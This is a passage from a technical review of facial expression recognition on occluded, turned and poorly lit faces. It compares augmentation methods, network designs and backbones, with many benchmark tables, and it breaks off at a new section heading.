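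Training on damaged images can help a lot when the test images are damaged in the same way. Ortmann, Wang and Putzar (2024), in *EmojiHeroVR*, cite an experiment in which Georgescu and Ionescu blacked out the upper half of AffectNet faces. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 37.7%, but a network that had also trained on blacked-out faces scored 49.2%, recovering just over half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss is probably unrecoverable because the brows and eyes are missing.

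A damaged training image keeps its label even when the damage hides the reason for it. Suppose a patch hides the mouth in 100 training pictures of faces with calm eyes, 60 labeled "happy" and 40 "neutral". The loss is lowest when the model outputs 60% happy for each one, so it classifies every such face as happy. In a clinic where most masked patients with calm eyes feel neutral, most of those readings would be wrong, because they reflect the mix of labels in the training pictures.

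A model trained on artificially occluded faces can also learn features specific to the artificial occlusion. A black rectangle has straight edges and one flat colour, so a network can learn to ignore black rectangles without learning to handle a hand covering part of the face.

### Fake headsets and real ones

Ortmann and colleagues tested whether training on damaged images helps. They filmed 37 people in virtual-reality headsets playing a game in which they copied the expressions of approaching emojis. They trained a small network, EfficientNet-B0, twice on more than 280,000 AffectNet pictures, once with the pictures unaltered and once with a black rectangle where a headset would sit. They tested both versions on the headset recordings and on KDEF, a set of posed studio portraits to which they added the same rectangles. The figures are accuracy in percent.

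| Training pictures | Studio portraits with fake headsets | Real headsets, eight test players |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, unaltered | 55.06 | 37.57 |
| AffectNet with black rectangles | 64.10 | 36.90 |
| Real headset pictures only | not reported | 69.84 |
| AffectNet with rectangles, plus real headset pictures | not reported | 74.74 |

Adding rectangles to the training images improved results by nine points on fake headsets but not at all on real ones. Training on about 2,000 real headset pictures from 21 other players helped far more than training on all of AffectNet with the rectangles added. Ortmann and colleagues conclude that their rectangles don't resemble real headsets closely enough.

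The recordings differ from AffectNet in other ways, such as the players posing under time pressure. Nobody filmed the players without headsets, so the test can't show how much of the error comes from the headset. Hallmen and colleagues saw a similar improvement on children's faces without headsets when they retrained only the final layer on the new collection's labels. The real headset pictures may therefore have helped partly by showing the network how these players pose.

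A network trained on both the rectangle images and the real headset images still beat one trained only on the headset images by almost five points, perhaps because AffectNet supplied a much wider range of faces.

Other researchers have tried to make synthetic occlusions more realistic. *Facial Expression Recognition Under Partial Occlusion from Virtual Reality Headsets* (2020) describes a patch with the dimensions of a real headset, scaled to the distance between the temples. For models that outline the visible part of a face, *Delving into High-Quality Synthetic Face Occlusion Segmentation Datasets* (2022) describes random shapes filled with photographed textures, with about 30% of the shapes partly transparent. That variety should make it harder for a network to learn just one kind of occlusion.

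Pasted hands raise a further problem, because a hand on the face can be part of the expression. According to *Hand2Face* (2017), affect research needs natural examples of hand-over-face gestures, which random rectangles don't provide. A hand pasted over a laughing mouth is also unrelated to the laugh, which may be rare in real life.

### CA-HOFT, step by step

Clean-anchored hard occlusion fine-tuning (CA-HOFT) is the most thorough recent attempt to improve robustness without losing accuracy on clean images. In *Compact Occlusion-Robust Facial Expression Recognition via Clean-Anchored Hard Occlusion Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Zhao, Dong and colleagues use it to train a standard ResNet-18 network in three stages.

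The first stage uses ordinary augmentation, including random erasing, which fills a small rectangle with random values in 15% of the pictures. The second shows the network two versions of each picture and in 80% of cases covers part of one with a black patch. The third stage replaces those patches with a harder selection called HardMix. When HardMix covers a face, it chooses among six patterns:

| Pattern | Probability | What the black patch covers |
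|---|---|---|
| Mask | 35% | The lower face, about a third of the picture |
| Mouth | 20% | A strip around the mouth |
| Eyes | 20% | A strip around the eyes |
| Half face | 10% | The left or right half |
| Random block | 10% | A square with sides 22% to 40% of the picture's width |
| Random region | 5% | The brows, eyes, nose or mouth |

HardMix places its patches at fixed positions, so it needs well-aligned training faces but no landmarks. Using the mask, mouth and eye patterns more often than the others seems to help a little. When Zhao and colleagues gave all six patterns equal probability, accuracy on naturally covered faces fell from 87.38% to 86.51%.

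Two things protect clean accuracy. The network keeps training on the uncovered version of each picture with its correct label (the clean branch). There is also a teacher, a frozen copy of the network from the end of the second stage, which receives only the uncovered version. The third stage minimises

loss = CE(clean) + a · CE(covered) + 0.60 · KL(teacher, clean) + 0.25 · KL(teacher, covered)

CE is the usual classification loss, *a* varies between 0.4 and 0.8 during the stage, and each KL term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher rates an uncovered smile as 85% happy and 10% surprise, the last term pushes the network towards the same split when a patch hides the mouth. The network therefore learns which wrong answers are close to correct, as well as which answer is correct.

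This may also teach the network to be as confident about a covered face as about a clear one. Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy and F1 but not whether the network's confidence matches how often it is right.

### The results with and without each part

Accuracies are percentages averaged over five training runs. The black mask covers the lower face, and the covered faces come from Wang and colleagues' natural subset of RAF-DB. Random erasing and all rows below it continue from the second stage.

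| Training | All test faces | Same faces with a black mask | Naturally covered faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 89.29 | 68.73 | 86.08 |
| Second stage | 89.47 | 76.11 | 86.35 |
| Random erasing | 89.27 | 74.23 | 85.83 |
| CutMix (patches from other training pictures) | 89.43 | 74.61 | 86.13 |
| Teacher without HardMix | 89.65 | 76.44 | 86.65 |
| HardMix without teacher | 89.21 | 74.21 | 85.69 |
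| HardMix and teacher, without clean branch | 89.08 | 76.69 | 85.75 |
| HardMix, teacher for clean view only | 89.57 | 76.87 | 86.62 |
| HardMix, teacher for covered view only | 89.46 | 76.75 | 86.78 |
| Full CA-HOFT | 90.08 | 77.41 | 87.38 |

HardMix without the teacher scored 5.5 points above the first stage on black masks but 0.4 points below it on naturally covered faces. Random erasing showed the same pattern, so testing only on black masks would make both methods look better than the first stage. Both also did worse on black masks than the second stage they started from, perhaps partly because the third stage covers fewer pictures.

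The full method recovered 8.7 points of accuracy on black masks but only 1.3 on real coverings. The first-stage network had lost only about three points on real coverings, so there was less to recover. Accuracy on all test faces also rose by 0.8 points, so part of the 1.3-point gain is probably a general improvement rather than protection from occlusion.

In a version that already used the teacher for the covered view, adding the clean branch, which uses the correct label for the uncovered picture, raised accuracy by 0.38 points on all faces, 0.06 on black masks and 1.03 on naturally covered faces. Removing both teacher terms from the full method lowered accuracy by 0.87, 3.20 and 1.69 points, respectively.

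These gains depend on the settings. When Zhao and colleagues raised the weight of the clean-view teacher term from 0.60 to 0.90, accuracy on naturally covered faces fell to 86.08%, the same as after the first stage. They had set the weight to 0.60 before this check, so they didn't choose it for its score, but another dataset might need a different value.

### From black patches to real coverings

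Zhao and colleagues also pasted cut-out photographs of glasses, masks, cups, scarves and phones, none of which the networks had trained on, onto the RAF-DB test faces. Average accuracy was 77.3% after the first stage, 80.1% for HardMix without the teacher and 81.2% for CA-HOFT, so the benefit of training on plain black patches carries over to objects with other colours and textures.

HardMix without the teacher beat the first stage by 5.5 points on black masks and 2.8 on pasted objects, but did slightly worse than the first stage on real coverings. The three tests hide different amounts of the face, so the appearance of the coverings may not be the only reason the results differ. Still, a good score on pasted objects is weak evidence of how a model will do on real coverings.

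Training also fails to recover most of the performance lost to masks. CA-HOFT scored 69.4% on images with pasted-on masks, up from 64.6% after the first stage but still more than 20 points below its score on the unaltered images.

The full method improved results on all three datasets of naturally occluded faces, though Zhao and colleagues used only one training run for these comparisons.

| Naturally covered faces | First stage (%) | CA-HOFT (%) | Extra faces correct |
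|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB subset, 734 pictures | 86.10 | 87.47 | 10 |
| AffectNet subset, 682 pictures | 60.12 | 63.78 | 25 |
| FED-RO, 400 pictures | 63.00 | 68.25 | 21 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain was statistically significant on AffectNet (p = 0.034) but not on RAF-DB (p = 0.21). The FED-RO result is the most relevant to a new setting because the network had trained only on RAF-DB, although FED-RO's 400 pictures are a small sample. Given the three results, the full method probably gives a small benefit on real coverings.

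ORSANet's accuracy on its version of the RAF-DB subset was only 0.28 points higher, and it needs landmarks and a map of facial regions for every picture. CA-HOFT needs no extra input to classify a picture, but its three training stages took 6.8 hours on a laptop graphics card, compared with 2.8 hours for the first stage alone.

Many published robustness figures come from models that already had some training on damaged images. Gao and colleagues trained all nine of their models with random erasing, random crops, flips and colour changes, and covering the mouth still lowered accuracy in every one. Their study can't show how much larger the drop would have been without this augmentation.

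### Damaged pictures and wrong labels together

Augmentation assumes that the label is correct. If a sad face is labeled "happy", training on a covered copy of it repeats the mistake. *D^3FER* (Tang, He and Jin, CVPR 2026) addresses damaged images and wrong labels together by showing the network a weakly and a strongly altered version of each image.

The supplement to *D3FER* (2026) describes a weakly and a strongly altered version of each training image. The weak version has a random crop of up to four pixels and sometimes a mirror flip. The strong version adds two random changes from a set that includes contrast, rotation, shifts and colour inversion. For the first ten passes through RAF-DB, the network trains on both versions with the original labels. After that, it keeps a queue of its recent predictions, uses their confidence to set a threshold for suspect labels, and corrects the labels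 it classifies as wrong.

The method keeps two copies of the network. One, called Query, learns in the usual way. The other, called Key, follows it slowly:

θ(Key) ← m · θ(Key) + (1 − m) · θ(Query)

When m is close to 1, a single batch of bad pictures barely changes the Key copy, which makes the final predictions. Training also pulls together the representations of faces with the same expression and pushes apart those with different expressions, which is meant to help with damaged pictures.

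Tang and colleagues report that the method beats earlier ones on the main web-photograph benchmarks. They also test it on subsets of naturally covered and turned faces, and with up to 30% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The strong alterations they name don't cover any part of the face, so any gain on covered faces probably comes from other parts of the training. A method that corrects labels from its own predictions could also turn confident errors into training data. RDFER, for example, consistently misread many fearful clips.

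*D2SP*, a framework for video, separates clips damaged by occlusion, dim light or blur from clips with wrong labels, and treats the two differently. It cleans the training data instead of adding damage to it.

### Mixing two faces

Mixing blends two training examples and their labels:

x = λ x₁ + (1 − λ) x₂ and y = λ y₁ + (1 − λ) y₂

*MIDAS* (Kawamura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to video by aligning the faces in two clips and blending the clips frame by frame. It draws the blending weight λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so in nearly half of the blends one clip makes up at least 90% of the picture. The labels come from the votes of DFEW's ten annotators, so a clip can be labelled 80% sad and 20% angry. The table gives WAR, then UAR, in percent, for a network trained on DFEW.

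| Training | Tested on DFEW | Tested on AFEW, another set of film clips |
|---|---|---|
| One label per clip | 64.31 / 54.03 | 40.72 / 38.20 |
| Annotators' votes as labels | 67.27 / 54.61 | 39.61 / 36.67 |
| Votes and mixing | 69.16 / 57.45 | 43.77 / 39.56 |

The votes alone produced more than half of the gain in WAR on DFEW. Mixing mattered more on AFEW, where the votes lowered both scores when used without it. The mixed network also recognised 28.7% of clips showing disgust, compared with 12.4% for HDF.

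Both datasets contain dim, covered and turned faces, but Kawamura and colleagues don't score those clips separately, so neither set of scores directly tests robustness to damaged images. A blend of two faces looks like a double exposure, which few cameras produce, so training on blends would protect against hands or shadows only indirectly, if at all.

### Colour changes and relighting

*Deep Learning-Based Facial Retargeting Using Local Patches* (January 2026) gives the clearest small example of what colour augmentation can do. Choi, Lee and colleagues transfer an actor's expressions from video to a cartoon character. They trained one version of their system with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation (each between half and double the original value) and to hue, and another without these changes. All the training video of the actor had the same lighting.

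They then filmed the same performer under different light and compared three similar expressions from the two recordings. Without colour augmentation, the character's mouth opened or closed by a different amount under the new light in all three cases. With it, the expressions stayed consistent. An affect model with the same fault could detect parted lips (AU25) when only the lighting had changed. The evidence is thin because it comes from one performer, three expressions and a comparison by eye.

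An older study of face identification found that a more elaborate kind of light augmentation lowered accuracy instead of raising it. *Dataset Augmentation for Pose and Lighting Invariant Face Recognition* (Crispell, Biris and colleagues, 2017) fitted a three-dimensional head model to each of about 2.4 million photographs and redrew the face with the head turned or lit from a random direction. Adding the turned heads to the original training photographs raised the share of people the network identified on the first attempt from 89.3% to 91.5%. Adding the relit faces lowered it to 87.5%, and all the other tested methods of adding only relit faces also lowered it.

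Crispell and colleagues suspect that training on harshly lit images made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs, and that the test set had too few harshly lit photographs to offset the loss. Their relighting method was also crude. It assumed that the original photograph was evenly lit from all sides, and it left out the shadows cast by the nose and brows. Those shadows probably disturbed the action-unit scores in Stratou and colleagues' experiment.

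Both results make sense if augmentation helps mainly when the test includes the same kind of change. Choi and colleagues tested under new light, while Crispell and colleagues used photographs in mostly ordinary light. A developer should therefore match the alterations to the rooms where people will use the system, and also check accuracy in good light. Zhao and colleagues change brightness by no more than 15% in training, although the commercial services that Yang, Wang and colleagues tested already coped well with changes of 25%.

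Colour changes of this kind can't imitate a lamp at the side, but better data for relighting now exists. *POLAR* (2025) describes a dataset of faces making 16 expressions, recorded by 32 cameras under 156 lamps lit one at a time. Because light is additive, software can combine these pictures to show the same expression under almost any arrangement of the lamps, with real shadows. It is not yet known whether training on such pictures makes an affect model more robust to side lighting.

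### Misalignment and clutter

Choi and colleagues also rotated their training images by up to 10 degrees and shifted and rescaled them by up to 5%. These ranges would cover the 5.7-degree tilt from one misplaced eye point, but not the 9% shrinkage from the other error in the same example. Their system transferred sideways head tilts correctly but failed on turns and nods, as expected from the geometry.

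Showing the network redrawn heads can help with turns. It did so for Crispell and colleagues and for Belmonte and colleagues' motion method.

The black borders that Sun and Gao added are one of the few crop errors with a measured effect, which was small. No published test appears to compare how well expression models trained with and without random shifts handle a misplaced crop. Random shifts that differ from frame to frame are also untested and could do harm, because a network that learns to ignore a pixel of movement per frame may also ignore a faint smile.

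For clutter, the obvious augmentation is to cut the person out and paste them onto other backgrounds, keeping the same label. Kawamura and colleagues mention that action recognition researchers already mix backgrounds between videos, but comparable results for affect models are hard to find. Pasting would directly break the link between a background and a label, such as hospitals and sadness, whereas CLEF is designed to subtract it afterwards. It could also leave outlines and mismatched light that the network learns to recognise, as can happen with black rectangles. Any improvement might not show up in scores on EMOTIC or CAER-S, where relying on the background tends to raise the score.

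## Which network designs cope better with hidden or turned faces?

Designs made for covered or turned faces help, but recent ones beat a well-trained plain network by only about one to three points, and much of that gain also appears on ordinary faces. These designs give more weight to the visible regions, supply knowledge of how a face is laid out, or reconstruct the hidden part. Researchers often compare designs built on different backbones, which can make a design look better than it is.

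### Weighing the visible regions

Wang and colleagues, who built the Occlusion- and Pose- test sets, designed the Region Attention Network (RAN) for hidden or turned faces. It cuts five crops from the aligned face. Three are 75% of the face's size and come from the upper left, upper right and lower centre. The other two are 85% and 90% of its size and come from the middle. The network enlarges each crop to full size and passes all five, along with the whole face, through the same backbone. This produces a feature vector F₀ for the whole face and F₁ to F₅ for the crops.

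A small layer then gives each view a weight between 0 and 1:

μᵢ = σ(Fᵢ · q)

Here q is a list of learned numbers, and σ is the same function as in CLEF. The weighted average of the views is

Fₘ = Σ μᵢFᵢ / Σ μᵢ

Suppose there are only three views, with weights of 0.5 for the whole face, 0.9 for an upper crop and 0.2 for a lower crop in which a hand covers the mouth. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.6, gives shares of 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.125. If a feature that responds to raised cheeks has values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three views, its plain average is 0.5 and its weighted average is 0.65. The covered crop gets an eighth of the weight instead of a third. But the hand still affects the whole-face view, because each weight applies to an entire view.

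The first weight depends only on the view itself. A second one compares each view with the average:

νᵢ = σ([Fᵢ : Fₘ] · q′)

The brackets mean that the network joins the two lists end to end. It then averages the joined lists, weighting each by the product μᵢνᵢ. If the second weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, the products are 0.30, 0.72 and 0.06, and the upper crop's share rises to two thirds.

Wang and colleagues also added a region-biased loss, because particular regions define most expressions:

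L = max[0, 0.02 − (μ_max − μ₀)]

where μ_max is the largest weight of any crop and μ₀ the weight of the whole face. In the example, the best crop leads by 0.4, so the loss is zero. If the whole face had 0.9 and the best crop 0.5, the loss would be 0.42, and training would push the crop's weight up. Margins larger than 0.02 quickly lowered accuracy, so the whole face evidently matters too.

The table shows accuracy in percent for a plain ResNet-18, then for RAN built on the same network.

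| Dataset | Covered faces | Turned more than 30° | Turned more than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPlus | 73.33 → 83.63 | 78.11 → 82.23 | 75.50 → 80.40 |
| AffectNet | 49.48 → 58.50 | 50.10 → 53.90 | 48.50 → 53.19 |
| RAF-DB | 80.19 → 82.72 | 84.04 → 86.74 | 83.15 → 85.20 |

Much of RAN's largest gain, 10.3 points on covered FERPlus faces, came from the crops. When Wang and colleagues trained the plain network on the crops as extra pictures, it scored 79.92% on those faces, which accounts for 6.6 of the 10.3 points. The weights and the new loss added the other 3.7 points, but only about one point on turned faces. RAN also took about four times as long per picture as the plain network, 0.025 seconds against 0.006.

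RAN may do slightly worse than the plain network on uncovered faces. On the full FERPlus test set, RAN scored 88.55% and the plain network 87.60%, a difference of about 34 pictures. On the 605 covered pictures alone, RAN got about 62 more right. If the same trained networks produced both sets of figures, RAN got about 28 fewer of the uncovered faces right, a drop of about one percentage point.

Other designs soon overtook RAN. *Occlusion-Adaptive Deep Network for Robust Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) reports scoring 5.5 points higher than RAN on covered AffectNet faces and more than 7 points higher on turned ones. RAN is now mainly of historical interest, though its test sets are still the standard ones.

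### Adding a map of the face

ORSANet, the most accurate of the nine models tested under artificial masks, uses two extra networks that Zhai and colleagues did not retrain. One produces a segmentation map, which labels each pixel as skin, eye, mouth and so on. The other supplies landmarks. At each position, the map adjusts the image features x:

x′ = γ(m) · norm(x) + β(m)

Here m is the information from the map at that position, norm puts the features on a common scale, and γ and β are learned functions. If β is zero, a γ of 1.5 on the mouth and 0.2 on the background turns a feature value of 1 into 1.5 and 0.2 respectively. ORSANet applies this step twice, first for the overall layout and then for finer detail.

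The network uses cross-attention to combine landmarks with image features. It compares each landmark feature with every position in the image features and gives the best matches the most weight. It does this at several scales, then adds the landmark features back in.

ORSANet also has an extra loss for expressions that it easily confuses. The loss compares the score of the correct class only with that of the highest-scoring wrong class, after multiplying the wrong class's score by 1 + (1 − P), where P is the probability that the model gives the correct class. For example, if the correct class "sad" scores 2 with P at 0.5 and "neutral" scores 1.5, the multiplication raises the "neutral" score to 2.25 and the loss from 0.47 to 0.83. If the wrong class's score is negative, however, the published formula lowers it further and reduces the loss.

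Zhai and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured accuracy, in percent:

| Version | RAF-DB, all faces | RAF-DB, covered faces | Occlu-FER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ORSANet | 92.28 | 87.75 | 68.07 |
| Without the segmentation map | 92.15 | 85.44 | 67.27 |
| Without cross-attention to landmarks | 91.99 | 85.35 | 67.32 |
| With a single scale | 92.05 | 85.98 | 67.55 |
| Without adding the landmarks back | 92.02 | 86.36 | 67.71 |
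| Without the extra loss | 92.22 | 87.43 | 67.82 |

Removing the map lowered the score by 0.13 points on all faces and by 2.31 points on covered ones, as expected if the map helps specifically with occlusion. The differences amount to only about 17 of the 735 covered faces and 7 of the 880 pictures in Occlu-FER, and the table gives no spread between training runs. Still, every removal lowered all three scores.

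The segmentation map is also ORSANet's main weakness. Zhai and colleagues show low-quality and unusual faces on which segmentation errors can limit recognition. The map may therefore be wrong for a blurred face in a dark room, when the model most needs an accurate one. Their count of 6.9 billion operations per picture covers only the parts they trained and leaves out the segmentation and landmark networks, which must also process every picture.

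### Patches centred on landmarks

*LDR-Net* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a landmark program to place 98 points on the face, then cuts a small patch around each point from two levels of the backbone's features. Transformer layers learn how the patches relate to one another, for example how a raised cheek relates to a lip corner. A parallel branch processes the whole face, and learned weights combine the predictions of the two branches.

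Fixed crops can miss the mouth when the head turns, while patches centred on landmarks move with the face. But LDR-Net uses all 98 landmarks without filtering, so when a hand covers the mouth, some patches will show the hand. Lu and colleagues list tests with noisy, shifted and missing landmarks as future work.

They do report the scores of their plain backbone on the same test sets, scores that many papers leave out. The backbone is IR-50, a 50-layer network that comes from face identification. AffectNet here has seven classes, and all figures are accuracy in percent.

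| Test faces | Plain IR-50 | LDR-Net | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, all | 90.87 | 92.11 | 1.24 |
| RAF-DB, covered | 87.76 | 89.80 | 2.04 |
| RAF-DB, turned 30° or more | 91.18 | 92.70 | 1.52 |
| RAF-DB, turned 45° or more | 91.04 | 92.65 | 1.61 |
| AffectNet, all | 64.91 | 67.14 | 2.23 |
| AffectNet, covered | 64.70 | 67.06 | 2.36 |
| AffectNet, turned 30° or more | 61.81 | 64.38 | 2.57 |
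| AffectNet, turned 45° or more | 60.74 | 63.33 | 2.59 |

LDR-Net recognises expressions better overall, but there is little sign that it protects against occlusion in particular. On AffectNet, its gain on covered faces was only 0.13 points larger than its gain on all faces. On RAF-DB the difference was 0.8 points, or about six pictures. Turned faces were no harder than average on RAF-DB, even for the plain network, perhaps because of the mix of expressions among them.

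Lu and colleagues also tested LDR-Net on near-infrared pictures of 12 people at the wheel, some with partly covered faces. With a random split of the 1,106 pictures, it scored 99.10%. When they held out one person at a time for testing, it averaged 86.24%, with scores for individuals ranging from 68.57% to 100%. They attribute much of that spread to missing expressions in some people's data. Most of the 13-point gap between the two tests probably comes from the random split, which puts pictures of the same person in both training and test data.

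### Reconstructing what is hidden

Another approach is to fill in the covered part and then classify the completed face. In principle, the probability of an expression e given the visible part v is

P(e | v) = Σₕ P(e | v, h) P(h | v)

where h runs over everything that the hidden part might look like. A system that paints in one face keeps only one h. Suppose that the visible part suggests a 60% chance of a smile behind the hand and a 40% chance of a neutral mouth. A classifier that gives "happy" 95% with the smile and 5% with the neutral mouth should arrive at 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. If the system paints in the smile, the classifier outputs 95%.

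Reconstructing the hidden part of a face can't recover an expression that left no trace in the visible part. It can still help, because it removes the misleading edges of a hand covering the face and gives the classifier a whole face like those it was trained on.

Lee, Lee and Yoo (2023), in *Latent-OFER*, do this in three steps. Their network divides the face into 196 patches and detects the covered ones. The detector learns only what ordinary face patches look like, by pulling their features towards a common centre c:

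minimise (1/n) Σ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

Φ(xᵢ) denotes the features of patch i, and the full formula adds a term that keeps the network's parameters small. The detector treats any patch whose features are too far from the centre as covered, so it can flag objects that were not in its training data.

A transformer then fills in the missing patches, and a second network sharpens them by blending the patch it filled in just before, the most similar visible patch, and the patch at the mirrored position on the other side of the face. Training rewards reconstructions that a classifier assigns the same expression as the original face. Without this reward, accuracy on reconstructed RAF-DB faces fell from 80.1% to 78.9%.

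Finally, a classifier built on ResNet-18 combines the completed picture with the transformer's features, but only at the half of the positions that matter most for the expression. On posed KDEF portraits with pasted objects, the full system scored 86.7%. The score fell to 78.5% without the reconstruction and to 82.7% without the transformer's features.

The best evidence on reconstruction by itself is in Lee, Lee and Yoo's *Supplementary Material for Latent-OFER* (2023), which tests the same reconstruction step in front of four ordinary expression models. The table compares the models' scores on the covered pictures with and without that step, in percent.

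| Model | RAF-DB with pasted objects | AffectNet with pasted objects | KDEF with pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACL | 76.0 → 72.4 | 49.6 → 50.6 | 68.9 → 83.4 |
| RUL | 77.1 → 77.6 | 52.2 → 54.1 | 51.2 → 85.2 |
| DAN | 76.1 → 78.5 | 51.1 → 51.5 | 70.8 → 84.6 |
| EAC | 78.6 → 79.1 | 54.9 → 51.9 | 67.6 → 85.6 |

Reconstruction added an average of 20 points on KDEF, but the average change on the two sets of web photographs was less than a tenth of a point. This is probably because the researchers had trained the detector on KDEF pictures. Lee and colleagues warn that a reconstruction module trained on a single dataset may not adapt to others.

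On the naturally covered RAF-DB faces, Latent-OFER scored 84.2%, 1.5 points above RAN. But *Adaptive Graph-Based Feature Normalization for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) had reported 86.53% a year earlier without reconstruction. On FED-RO, the small set of naturally covered faces, Latent-OFER reached 71.8%, and LDR-Net later reached 73.75%. Latent-OFER classified 40% of FED-RO's fearful faces as surprised. Lee and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels in the dataset, but many expression models make the same mistake on other data.

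Reconstructing the hidden parts of a face can improve recognition of one expression and worsen it for another. *Electromyography-Informed Facial Expression Reconstruction for Physiological-Based Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) reports tests on faces partly hidden by electrodes that measure muscle activity. The electrodes lowered average accuracy from 73.5% to 45.9%. MCGAN, a generative network, raised it to 60.9%, and the paper's own system, EIFER, raised it to 55.6%. Accuracy for disgust rose from 15.9% with the electrodes visible to 75.6% with MCGAN and 61.6% with EIFER. Accuracy for fear fell from 46.0% to 33.9% with MCGAN and 27.8% with EIFER. Five other reconstruction programs gave lower average accuracy than the covered pictures did without reconstruction.

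*Occlusion-Robust FAU Recognition by Mining Latent Space of Masked Autoencoders* (2022) describes a detector that identifies facial action units without reconstructing the face. It uses the internal features of a network trained to fill in missing image patches. Its performance on half-covered faces was comparable to its performance on uncovered ones, perhaps partly because action units tend to occur together. A detector could infer a hidden lip-corner pull (AU12) from raised cheeks (AU6), but this inference would fail when someone raises their cheeks without smiling.

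For video, *Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition under Partial Occlusion with Optical Flow Reconstruction* (2020) proposes reconstructing the movement of the hidden area instead of its appearance. This suits faces because their movement spreads beyond the covered area, as Poux and colleagues found.

*OFER* (2024) comes closest to the formula above. For each covered face, it generates a set of 3D faces with different expressions in the hidden area. It doesn't label emotions, but a developer could classify every face in the set and average the results, so a hidden mouth would make the prediction less confident.

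### The effect of the backbone

Lu and colleagues report that LDR-Net scores 89.80% on covered RAF-DB faces, 2.86 points above MRAN, the best earlier method in their comparison. Their plain IR-50 scores 87.76%, already 0.82 points above MRAN, so only the other 2.04 points come from LDR-Net's design. MRAN starts from a different network, a ResNet-18, according to the comparison by Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) in *LaCoVL-FER*.

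Comparing results from several papers shows how much the starting point matters. All the scores below are percentages for naturally covered RAF-DB faces.

| Network | Backbone | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | ResNet-18 | 80.19 | Wang and colleagues |
| RAN | ResNet-18 | 82.72 | Wang and colleagues |
| Latent-OFER | ResNet-18 | 84.2 | Lee and colleagues |
| Plain network | ResNet-18 | 86.08 | Zhao and colleagues |
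| MRAN | ResNet-18 | 86.94 | Lu and colleagues |
| CA-HOFT | ResNet-18 | 87.38 | Zhao and colleagues |
| ORSANet | IR-50 | 87.75 | Zhai and colleagues |
| Plain network | IR-50 | 87.76 | Lu and colleagues |
| LDR-Net | IR-50 | 89.80 | Lu and colleagues |

The two plain ResNet-18 networks differ by almost six points, which is more than RAN or Latent-OFER gained over the weaker one. The stronger one was trained with random erasing, and its training probably differed in other ways too. A new design tested against the weaker network will show a large gain, but some of that gain will disappear against the stronger one.

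ORSANet and the plain IR-50 are tied, with scores that differ by less than one picture. The segmentation map may still help, since ORSANet scored 85.44% without it. Two teams can also train the same backbone to different accuracies, and the subsets of covered faces may differ. But ORSANet's lead over older methods on covered faces could come largely from its backbone.

The backbone gap also appears on ordinary faces. In the LaCoVL-FER comparison, nine methods built on ResNet-18 score between 86.90% and 91.75% on RAF-DB, while the plain IR-50 scores 90.87%, higher than eight of them. With a ResNet-18, LDR-Net scored only 88.95%, below MRAN's 90.03%, although that version also lacked landmarks. This version has no scores on covered faces, so nobody can yet compare LDR-Net and MRAN there on equal terms.

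Pretraining can matter more than the backbone. *Landmark Guidance Independent Spatio-channel Attention and Complementary Context Information based Facial Expression* (2020) reports that ResNet-50 averaged 51.0% on RAF-DB when trained from scratch, 73.9% after pretraining on general photographs and 76.3% after pretraining on face identities. The paper's own design averaged 88.5%, 12 points above the best of these. But a plain ResNet-50 in *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) also scored 88.49%, so much of the 12-point gain may reflect a weak baseline.

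RAN, Latent-OFER, LDR-Net and *Facial Expression Recognition with Visual Transformers and Attentional Selective Fusion* (2021) all use backbones pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, a face-identity dataset. The 2021 design and RAN also share the same backbone, ResNet-18, which makes comparing them unusually fair. The 2021 design scored 83.95% on covered RAF-DB faces, 1.2 points above RAN, and 88.35% on faces turned 45 degrees or more, 3.2 points above RAN.

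A larger backbone doesn't always help, and testing on a single dataset can hide its benefit. In *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition*, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 scored almost the same on RAF-DB (88.40% and 88.49%), but 58.05% and 70.13% on FERPlus without further training. On the film clips of AFEW, *Expression Snippet Transformer for Robust Video-based Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) reports 54.26% with ResNet-18, 51.99% with ResNet-34 and 53.12% with ResNet-50. The deeper networks needed about twice as much computation and scored lower, perhaps because AFEW is small.

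### Numbers that change between papers

RAN's own paper reports 86.90% accuracy on RAF-DB, as do Lee and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and the LaCoVL-FER comparison. Zhai and colleagues list RAN's accuracy as 88.90%. This is most likely a mistyped digit, though a retrained copy of RAN could also differ by that much. The higher figure would put RAN ahead of EfficientFace, which scores 88.36%, but the lower one puts it about 1.5 points behind.

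AffectNet figures are harder to compare because some papers use seven classes and others eight. Seven classes are easier, since the model has one fewer wrong answer to choose from. RAN's 59.50% is an eight-class result from training with extra copies of rare expressions. The LaCoVL-FER comparison lists it as a seven-class result, and lists RAN's result without the extra copies, 52.97%, under eight classes.

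The same mix-up of seven-class and eight-class scores inflates LDR-Net's lead on covered AffectNet faces. Lu and colleagues compare its seven-class score of 67.06% with RAN's 58.50%, a lead of 8.6 points. But RAN's score is for eight classes, because Wang and colleagues took their covered faces from the full validation set of 4,000 pictures. LDR-Net scores 64.28% on eight classes, so its lead is 5.8 points. The plain IR-50 accounts for 4.2 of those points, since it scores 62.66% on the same test.

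Papers also differ in which training run they report. The LaCoVL-FER scores are the best of five runs. For LDR-Net on RAF-DB, the headline figure of 92.11% is only 0.13 points above the five-run average, but reporting the best run can raise a less stable network's score much more. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch on RAF-DB averaged 51.0%, and its best run reached 59.87%.

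## Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Large pretrained models raise accuracy on some sets of covered faces but don't solve the problem. Frozen CLIP with a small trained add-on scores 91.4% on RAF-DB's covered faces, and a single linear layer on the same network already scores 89.8%. Vision-language models, which answer questions about a video, at best roughly match specialised expression models on ordinary clips. Hardly anyone has tested either kind of model on the same faces before and after degrading the images.

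### Matching pictures with captions

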